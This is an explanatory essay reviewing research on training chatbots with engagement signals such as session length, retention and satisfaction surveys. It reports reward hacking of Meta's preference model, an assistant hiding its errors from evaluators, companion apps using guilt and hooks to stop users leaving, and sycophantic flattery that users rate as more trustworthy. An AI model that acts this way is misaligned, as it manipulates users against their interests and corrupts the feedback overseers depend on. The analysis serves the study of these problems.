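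Unlike Wen and colleagues, Wu and Aji compared judges of different ability. In *Style Over Substance*, they gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Meta's heart experiment gives more reason to trust experts, since the reward model trained on experts' choices scored the original assistant higher than the one that kept saying goodbye.

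Evaluators cannot recover a fact that is absent from the log, even with expertise and more time. An expert might estimate more accurately what missing information implies, and Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would give correct feedback on average, though they consider this unrealistic. Building the evaluator's beliefs into the training produced the best policy in three of their four test cases. The exception was the CUDA example in the table, where the assistant still hid its errors. An evaluator who tried to run CUDA would discover the failure regardless of what the log omitted.

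## Session length in social chatbots

A company can measure session length by counting messages, without asking anyone to judge an answer, so this signal avoids evaluators' mistakes. It has other weaknesses, for which Meta's social chatbots are the best-documented case. Engagement was the stated goal of all fifteen versions in the *CharacterFlywheel* report. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran a week-long A/B test of each of the eight new versions.

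### What Meta counted

Nie and colleagues report two measures. *Engagement breadth* is the share of days in the test week on which the average user was active. *Engagement depth* is a total for the week, such as the number of messages sent, averaged over only the users who were active that week. Neither is strictly session length, since twenty messages count the same whether a user sends them in one sitting or five.

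Looking at either breadth or depth alone can be misleading. Suppose that 20 of 100 users open the chatbot during the week, on two days each, and send 30 messages each over the week. Breadth is 40 out of 700 user-days, or 5.7%, and depth is 30 messages per active user. If a new version leads five more people to send five messages each on a single day, breadth rises to 6.4% and depth falls to 25, although nobody sends fewer messages.

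Version 14 had the largest rise in breadth, at 8.8%. Version 13 had the largest rise in depth, at 19.4%, but its breadth rose by only 2.1%. Four of the eight versions improved both measures by statistically significant amounts. Some of the gain came from new features. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%, and the next version, which also sent images unprompted, raised it by another 2.1%.

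Meta trained mainly against a preference model, fitted to annotators' choices of the more engaging of two responses, and used neither measure as a training reward. Training adjusted only the last response in a fixed conversation, so the policy's horizon was a single message. But Meta chose which versions to keep based on a week of behaviour. That selection is also a slow form of optimisation, and it would favour versions that kept people talking, whether for good or bad reasons.

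### Why Meta did not reward predicted replies and thumbs

To help rank candidate responses for the training data, Meta used models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. It kept these models out of the reinforcement learning reward because they had several biases.

Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The question may have made the good answer possible, but the thumbs predictor learns to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. It also favours polite farewells, for the same reason as Meta AI's heart predictor.

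The balance of positive and negative labels also depends on what people are using the chatbot for. If romantic role-play gets a higher proportion of thumbs-up than image requests, a predictor can score well by recognising role-play, without learning what makes a reply good. This error cancels out when the policy compares two replies that stay in the same kind of conversation, but not when one of them turns an ordinary chat romantic.

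The last bias was spillover from earlier turns. Someone who has enjoyed ten messages will probably approve of the eleventh, and the predictors gave too much weight to that earlier mood and too little to the response itself. The chatbot also copied the style of the conversation so far. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from what the reward model saw, but this copying still raised the average number of emoji per response from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

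These objections apply more to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than to replies. A reply predictor should have nearly the opposite faults, since a clarifying question almost requires a reply and a farewell discourages one. Training an assistant on replies would probably make it ask more follow-up questions. A reply predictor would also give a lower score to an answer so complete that the user has no reason to write back.

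### How version 12 failed

Version 12 showed that a policy could exploit the preference model too, even though it was supposed to be the safer reward because Meta could control the quality of the annotators' choices.

| Version | Preference model's win rate, user traffic | Preference model's win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
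| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12's loss of depth is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.6%. There is stronger evidence that the version with the highest predicted gain on user traffic brought no real gain.

Meta then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Its own results only weakly support this limit. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 is at 68.1% in their table and had the best breadth result. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. The gap between the two win rates, which Meta now watches too, is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and under 6 for the others in the table. Any threshold is still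 partly a guess, because there has been only one clear failure.

The predictors of replies and thumbs ratings might not have revealed the problem. In a small study, their scores agreed closely with the preference model's and tended to rise from version 7 to version 12.

The A/B test revealed the exploitation by measuring real behaviour, but the failure doesn't show whether real engagement tracks benefit to users. Version 13's active users did much more with the chatbot, which may have made them happier or only busier, and another A/B test on engagement couldn't show which.

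### Removing the predictor

A company can prevent a policy from exploiting a predictor by not using one. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have 400 million daily users, tried this with its video recommendation system. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on each user's actual watch time. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so Kuaishou compared it with the same user's past viewing of videos of similar length. It used the top quarter of videos as good examples in training and those the user marked as disliked as bad ones, and ignored the rest.

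In A/B tests on the main app, the live reward raised time spent in the app by 0.299% over the older system, against 0.269% for a version trained with a reward model. The report gives no margins of error for this small difference. Comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and by 0.9% with the live reward. Each system improved most on what its reward contained. The two systems are hard to compare directly because the reward model combined several goals, while the live reward was mostly watch time.

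In an earlier trial, Kuaishou trained its new system only on videos that its traditional system had picked. Watch time rose by 1.05%, but comments fell by 5.0% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.9%. When Kuaishou added the new system's own picks to the training data, comments rose by 6.4% instead. Watch time rose in both cases, so Kuaishou could not have used it to tell which version people found more worth discussing.

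The OneRec team argue that live feedback avoids reward hacking. It does prevent a policy from exploiting errors in a reward model, but the policy can still increase watch time by *swaying the judgement* or *changing the user*. The method is also harder to apply to a chatbot. Many people watch the same video, whereas a chatbot writes a new response each time, and session length is a single number for the whole conversation.

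### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

Companion apps provide evidence that real engagement can rise without users enjoying themselves more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, hooks or other pressure to stay, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used such pressure.

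The audit doesn't establish where the habit came from. The five apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, which gives their developers a reason to train on session length, and that would explain the habit. Clingy characters written by the apps' users, or dialogue the models learned from romantic fiction, would also explain it.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They randomly assigned the chatbot's reply, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined being the user, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

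| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

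Curiosity helped explain why the hook kept people chatting, and anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after every kind of manipulative reply. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. In a replication with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while the expected enjoyment of continuing stayed at about 57. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had responded to a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

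The last column of the table matters for training because a company might try to discourage manipulation by also penalising whatever makes users want to quit. This penalty would count against guilt and coercion but not against the hook, which held people longest and did not raise their intention to quit. Combining session length with the penalty would therefore steer a policy towards the hook, the tactic that users object to least.

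The experiment is limited because participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions, after a single chat with an unfamiliar chatbot, and their intentions to quit concerned an imaginary app. The extra time was also short, but small effects add up. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% of real conversations on Flourish. If a hook added 82 seconds to each of those conversations, average session length would rise by about 1%, assuming sessions average 15 minutes. That is twice the gain in app time that Kuaishou reported on its main app for the finished OneRec-V2.

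Longer conversations can also accompany more serious problems. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are only correlations, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to have such exchanges. But a reward model for session length would learn from the same correlations, and training a policy with it could reinforce professions of love.

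### Attempts to train on conversation length

The closest published experiments optimize a proxy for session length. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. They could not train a working predictor of how many more messages a user would send, so they predicted whether the user would reply at all. They then had the chatbot write 20 candidate responses and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of a reply.

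Selecting a chatbot's responses to keep users talking raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, and human judges liked the new responses no better than the old. Pang and colleagues suspect that provoking people makes them more likely to send another message. The rounding suggests that each percentage is based on about 200 responses, and if so, either increase could be due to chance. Selecting for a joyful reply of at least five words worked better. It halved controversial responses to 8.5%, and the judges preferred the result to the original. The content of a user's reply seems to be more informative than whether they replied.

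Newer work has mostly moved away from length. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, trained models on conversations with simulated users and rewarded them for how each conversation ended, such as how much the simulated user agreed to give to charity. They consider length a reasonable sign of engagement in casual chat, but think emotional expression means more when someone is seeking support.

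*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) addresses session length more directly. Its simulated user learned to end conversations at about the point where real users do, in preparation for training a chatbot by reinforcement learning. A developer could use such a simulator to reward long conversations without prolonging those of real users. But the chatbot might then learn to do whatever keeps the simulator talking, a general weakness of training with simulated users.

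### Longer sessions that leave users worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how users can freely choose to stay on a platform and still be worse off. It compares the platform to a party host who refills the crisps because the guests keep eating them. The guests may love crisps, or they may wish the host would take the bowl away.

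Their model concerns feeds of posts or videos, but it can also describe exchanges with a chatbot. The user has a considered self and an impulsive self. After each exchange, the considered self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the last reply was hard to resist and the user carries on regardless. The researchers call p *moreishness*. Each exchange that the considered self wants is worth v, and every exchange costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected session length L and net benefit B are

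L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

B = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the exchanges the user wanted, and the second covers those that follow. The user doesn't open the app if B would be negative.

Take v = 1.5 and W = 1, and start with q = 0.8 and no moreishness.

| Change to the chatbot | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 exchanges | 2.5 |
| Stays interesting for longer (q = 0.83) | 6 exchanges | 3.0 |
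| Harder to resist (p = 0.5) | 6 exchanges | 1.5 |
| Much harder to resist (p = 0.7) | 7.3 exchanges | 0.2 |
| Harder still (p = 0.75) | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

Sessions grow by 20% in both the second and third rows, which is about the size of Meta's best result for depth. The user gains 20% more from the chatbot in one row and 40% less in the other, but the company sees six exchanges in both. If the company keeps making the chatbot harder to resist, sessions keep growing until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

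The model assumes that users know in advance how much a visit will benefit them. Real users may take weeks to notice that they regret the time they spend with a chatbot, so a seven-day test could end while the metrics still look good. The assumption also suggests that breadth may be more informative than depth, because the considered self decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self can prolong the visit. Return visits are also an imperfect signal, but a version that raises depth a lot and breadth very little deserves more suspicion than one that raises both.

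### The case for engagement in entertainment

Time spent is a more reasonable goal for a product that people use for fun. A role-playing character has no correct answer to give, and someone who plays for longer has often had more of what they came for. Meta describes its chatbots as centred on entertainment, social connection and well-being.

This view holds in the model up to a point, because a reply can be both harder to resist and better. Suppose the value of each exchange, v, rises with moreishness, p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Net benefit then climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as p rises to 0.5 and sessions grow from five exchanges to six, but falls to zero at about eleven exchanges. A company could therefore help its users by lengthening sessions a little, but would leave them with no net benefit if it maximised session length.

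The harm also depends on W, the value of the user's time. For a bored passenger on a long train journey, W is close to zero, so even a chatbot that is very hard to stop using does little harm. The same chatbot does far more harm to someone who has to get up at six. A company can't tell these users apart by the number of messages, although the time of day might give it a clue.

Some of Meta's engagement gains probably reflected a better product. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Between versions 9 and 15, unnecessary refusals in tests on user traffic fell from 48.8% to 20.4%. Both changes give users good reason to talk for longer.

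The argument is weaker for people who use a companion because they are lonely or distressed, and the company can't identify those people from an app's label. It is also weaker when the extra time comes from a tactic meant to keep people chatting, since people in the farewell experiments stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more. Meta could have checked for this by asking a random sample of users in each test group whether they had meant to stop sooner, but Nie and colleagues report no such survey.

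## Retention as a measure of whether an assistant helps

The main argument for retention is that users decide whether to return after the conversation has ended, when the assistant's charm has less effect on them. Someone who stays too long in a chat can still decide not to open the app the next morning. By then, the assistant is no longer asking them to stay, and they may have cooked the recipe it suggested or received a reply to the email it helped them write.

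One objection to retention is that good help can remove the reason to return. Suppose one assistant writes a user's spreadsheet formulas every week, and another teaches her to write them herself in an afternoon. The second may have helped her more, but she will use it less. An assistant could also bring people back by leaving work half done or promising to reveal something tomorrow.

### What the timing of return visits can reveal

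Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turn the argument into a model of how people use feeds of recommended content. They start from Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between a considered self and an impulsive one. Time within a session mixes the two, so they look at when people come back. Each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, both because it was useful and because it was hard to resist:

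λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′))]

Here λ(t) is the rate of new visits at time t, μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway, and the sum runs over earlier visits, at times t′. Each earlier visit directly triggers an average of α₁ return visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The rates β₁ and β₂ set how quickly each effect fades. The key assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse fades sooner.

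Let β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in the researchers' simulations, with time measured in days. Suppose a gripping session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4.

| Return visits triggered directly | Gripping session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| After the first day | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| In total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A company that counts all return visits can't tell these sessions apart, and one that counts only returns within a day would favor the gripping one. Later returns are the evidence of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily active users by making each session engaging enough that people keep returning on impulse. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, whose users were more likely to return daily, may be an example.

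The researchers prove that if the two pulls fade at different rates, enough data on visits will separate them. In their simulations, the method failed when the rates were equal and worked well when they were 4 and 1. But the method can need a lot of data. One simulation used about a million visits by a single user, which would take 280 years at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest that a platform could pool data from similar users. The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is false for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations.

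More seriously, the model leaves out long-term addiction, and the researchers tested it only on data they had generated from the model itself. If an assistant creates an attachment that lasts for weeks, the effect on whether users return fades as slowly as the effect of real help, and a company using the model would mistake attachment for usefulness.

### How Pinterest replaces retention with a nearer signal

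Companies rarely use retention as a direct reward. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain the reasons at Pinterest, where people browse and save images, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Return visits are sparse and delayed, and any one recommendation is only partly responsible for them. Pinterest therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts return visits, and rewarded that behaviour.

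The researchers began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. To find out what set this group apart, the researchers examined about a thousand possible signals from the day in between, such as saves, clicks and searches. They divided each person's activity by the number of Pins shown and compared the result with that person's recent norm.

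After this adjustment for how much people had seen, clicks and light browsing across many subjects, which had seemed to predict return, were negatively related to it. Saving Pins and exploring chains of related Pins remained good signs, but all the signals together predicted return only modestly. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, the statistical model would correctly pick the one who became more active 65 to 70% of the time.

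The researchers then used session length to link these actions to retention. After opening and saving a Pin on the home feed, people had an expected 7.8 further feed views, compared with 4.45 for people who were only browsing. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner than those with shorter sessions.

Pinterest added rewards to its ranking system. One gives a recommended Pin credit for downloads, screenshots or saves later in the session, with less credit the later they happen. Another penalises Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. In A/B tests lasting three to four weeks, the first reward brought slightly more people back, increasing weekly active users by about 0.1%. It also increased sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and time in the app by 0.10%.

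But it also has the same weakness as session length. The argument links deeper actions to longer sessions and longer sessions to faster return, but sessions can grow because they are useful or because they are hard to leave. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these links is observational, so, like the link between hearts and retention at Meta AI, they may partly reflect differences between people.

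The link between long sessions and return visits may not even hold for chatbots. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the 10% of users who had the longest conversations with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, came back for fewer sessions than average. This is also only a correlation.

Pinterest's first attempt at the penalty shows why a company should keep measuring retention itself. The company penalised any Pin that a user left within a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement falling among less active users. Pinterest cut the limit to half a second for that group, and the trend in active users then turned positive for everyone.

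*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another Pinterest experiment, which trained recommendations on whether people later went back to the Pins they saved. This signal stays closer to the original argument for retention. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, measures of people returning to saved Pins and clicking on them rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. For an assistant, the equivalent might be whether someone reopens an old answer a week later to use it. This would be easier to attribute to a particular response than a general return to the app would be, although people might also reopen an old conversation because it flattered them.

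### Thirty-day retention at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early chatbot experiment that measured retention over a month. It was run at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that is long out of date.

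The researchers trained three small reward models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third whether both would happen. Each version of the chatbot used one of these models to choose its replies by best-of-N sampling. They assigned separate groups of new users to each version and to a chatbot with no reward model, then compared the share of each group that was active 30 days after their first conversation.

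| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users normally remained after a month (an invented figure), the best version would keep about 13%. Its lead over the second-best version is within the margins of error.

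The reward that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least, which supports the idea that conversation length and retention measure different things. Someone who regenerates a reply has found it unsatisfactory, so avoiding such replies probably improved the product. The advantage over the original chatbot also kept growing through the month, so users were probably not responding only to novelty.

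Chai didn't use retention as a reward. Irvine and colleagues call it challenging and expensive to measure, because the same people have to use the same chatbot for the whole period. They usually tested a new reward model for about twelve hours and ran the month-long test only if the model beat the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, the version that avoided regenerated replies might never have reached the longer test, although it improved retention twice as much as the version that kept people talking.

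The study didn't measure whether users were better off. GPT-J probably wrote many replies that made little sense, and avoiding those is an easy way to help users. A current assistant has fewer such faults to fix, so a company that wants higher retention may have to get it another way, possibly by making users attached to the assistant.

Later company reports don't settle whether retention measures how much an assistant helps. The week-long tests that Nie and colleagues describe were too short to measure monthly retention. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, but its post gives no figures comparing return rates with how much people were helped. The link between hearts and return visits at Meta AI doesn't show that either signal rises with how much users benefit.

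### Wanting to return without being better off

Two month-long trials tested whether people can grow more attached to a chatbot without benefiting from it. Kirk and colleagues report that British participants found warm chatbots more engaging but no more helpful. They also asked participants about attachment and well-being. They distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* more of it, since people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The table compares the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots with the cold ones.

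| Outcome | Effect of the warm versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Emotional and social health after a month | No discernible effect |

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they can attribute these differences to the chatbot's behaviour. The lead in engagingness shrank over the month, while sadness at parting increased, especially in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was faster with the warm versions.

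About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Random variation in ratings would produce some of these cases, so the difference between versions is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. They estimate one more for every 11 when comparing people who had emotional conversations with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

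Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest. By the study's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to that moderate setting. A company wouldn't need to build an extremely warm companion to produce this attachment.

The topic of conversation also mattered. After a month, people assigned to discuss their feelings were 7.5 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than those assigned to discuss politics, but their emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations did not necessarily do harm. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later. The emotional group had about the same emotional health as these people, and the politics group had better. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the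 two trials.

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so their trial doesn't show whether people would have kept coming back by choice. The question about the future concerned AI companionship in general, not the particular chatbot. At the end, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but the warm versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. The trial is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour can increase wanting without improving well-being, but it is only a reasonable guess that the extra wanting would lead to more visits.

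The other trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, is better known for a correlation than for its randomised results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

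Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Those who spent longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But nobody was assigned to heavy use, and someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both become lonelier and chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than going without.

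The comparison between voice and text makes it harder to treat heavy use as a sign of harmful design. People given the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, yet at the same amount of use they were less lonely and less dependent than text users. This comparison isn't purely randomized, because the voice affected how long people talked. The voice's advantages also faded among heavier users. A company can reasonably treat heavy daily use as a reason to look more closely at how someone is doing, but not as proof that the assistant caused any problem it finds.

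### Separating benefit from habit and attachment

Retention is most convincing as evidence that an assistant helps when leaving is easy, the user returns days later with a new task, and earlier tasks went well. It is less convincing when an employer provides only one assistant, or when switching to a rival would mean losing years of saved conversations. Payment adds only a little evidence, because although OpenAI expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them, people who are attached to a chatbot may also pay for it.

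Two experiments could separate the likely reasons users stay. In the first, a company pays randomly chosen users to spend two weeks with a rival assistant, helps them move their files and saved notes, and then lets them choose freely between the two assistants. In the second, it pays other users to take a two-week break from all assistants and measures how the break affects their work and well-being. The table gives expected results, not measured ones.

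| Why the user keeps returning | After two paid weeks with a rival | During a break from all assistants |
|---|---|---|
| This assistant helps more than others | Goes back | Tasks go worse |
| Switching is too much trouble | Often stays with the rival | Tasks go worse |
| Habit | Often stays with the rival | Little changes |
| Attachment | Goes back | Misses the assistant, but tasks go no worse |

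Neither experiment is enough by itself. Users may return after trying a rival because the assistant helps them or because they are attached to it, and a break can't show whether an assistant is uniquely good or merely hard to leave. Companionship may involve no task, so the company would have to look at well-being and time with other people instead. It should also check after the first few days of a break, since someone who is attached may feel worse at first and then recover.

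Suggesting breaks does not necessarily drive users away. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models recommendation feeds on the assumption that long use depletes people's interest. Under that assumption, even a platform that cares only about long-term engagement has a reason to suggest breaks. A company could add a break to an ordinary A/B test. Suppose a new version of an assistant raises second-week retention from 50% to 54%. If its users miss it more during the break than the old version's users miss theirs, but their work and well-being suffer no more, the gain is more likely to come from attachment than from better help.

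Recruitment would be difficult, because someone deeply attached to an assistant is unlikely to volunteer to give it up for two weeks. The company would have to compare how many people refuse in each group, or the users it most needs to learn about could be missing from the results.

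## Stated satisfaction with flattering chatbots

A company that can't tell from return visits whether users are benefiting or only attached can survey a random sample of them. Thumbs ratings, by contrast, come only from people who choose to give them. A thumbs-up might also mean almost anything, whereas in a survey the company can ask whether the answers were accurate, whether users trust the assistant, or whether they regret the conversation. If few people reply, much of the benefit of random sampling disappears, because the responses again come mainly from volunteers.

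A survey shares one weakness with the button because users respond to both based on beliefs the assistant has just shaped. Suppose the woman considering her friend's café starts out 70% sure it will succeed. A flattering answer makes her 85% sure, so she thinks it has an 85% chance of being right. An honest warning lowers her confidence to 55%, so she thinks the warning has only a 45% chance of being right. Both answers move her by 15 points, but she rates the flattering one as far more accurate. She might change her mind after seeing how the café does, or if the company asks again weeks later.

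### Advice about personal conflicts

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments with 2,405 people in the US, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum.

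In the third experiment, participants talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the flattering version changed participants' answers. Most questions used a seven-point scale, and the trust scale ran from 0 to 7.

| Question | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801) | Real conflict (800) |
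|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Am I willing to repair the relationship? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Do I trust its competence? | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Do I trust its morals? | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would I use it again for this? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company might well put the last four questions in a survey, and the answers to all four favoured flattery. Asking about specific qualities didn't help, since the moral trust scale already covered whether the assistant was truthful, genuine and had integrity. Participants were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the dispute after a flattering reply (50%) than after a critical one (75%).

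The second experiment also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute about as much as the supposed person did. A company therefore can't take a low trust score as a sign that its assistant has little influence.

The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. This matters most for the real conflicts, where the critical version condemned the user's behaviour whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well and had good reason to rate that version poorly. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of misplaced satisfaction, because outsiders had judged the flattered person to be in the wrong. However, participants had less at stake in someone else's dispute.

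### Whether users see flattery as bias

A company could correct for flattery if users recognised it as bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which was told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

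Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation.

Participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. The challenging chatbot argued against them, as instructed, so they had some reason to call it biased, but they did not notice that the validating one was equally one-sided. If a company penalised responses that users considered biased, its assistant would learn to stop disagreeing.

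Cheng and colleagues report similar confusion about objectivity in their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had flattered or criticised them. In the later experiment on imagined conflicts, flattery influenced people more if they thought their adviser was objective.

The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of a chatbot's validation from the effect of the facts it presented. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. Enjoyment ratings would therefore reward a chatbot for validation but largely fail to reflect the selective facts that made attitudes more extreme.

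### How much flattery people want

These experiments compare flattery with criticism, but a company usually has to decide how agreeable to make an assistant that is already fairly agreeable. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were instructed to flatter the user, either mildly or strongly, and one was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. The researchers separately measured how often each version still gave the correct answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

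| Version | Correct answers after pushback | Satisfaction, relative to accuracy-first | Respectfulness, relative to accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

Participants reported no detectable increase in satisfaction, respect or trust when the chatbot flattered them more than the default version did. These results suggest that training on satisfaction would push a model to become as agreeable as the default but hardly further. Such training would also do little to discourage further flattery, since participants were about as satisfied with a version that gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. They had little chance to notice this weakness because they were discussing matters of opinion. With only about 50 people per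 version, the study could also have missed modest differences.

The study also doesn't prove that people dislike accuracy. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected to how it disagreed. In a second study, 198 people used the same versions of the assistant to improve two emails, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. Naveed and Fain suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal one.

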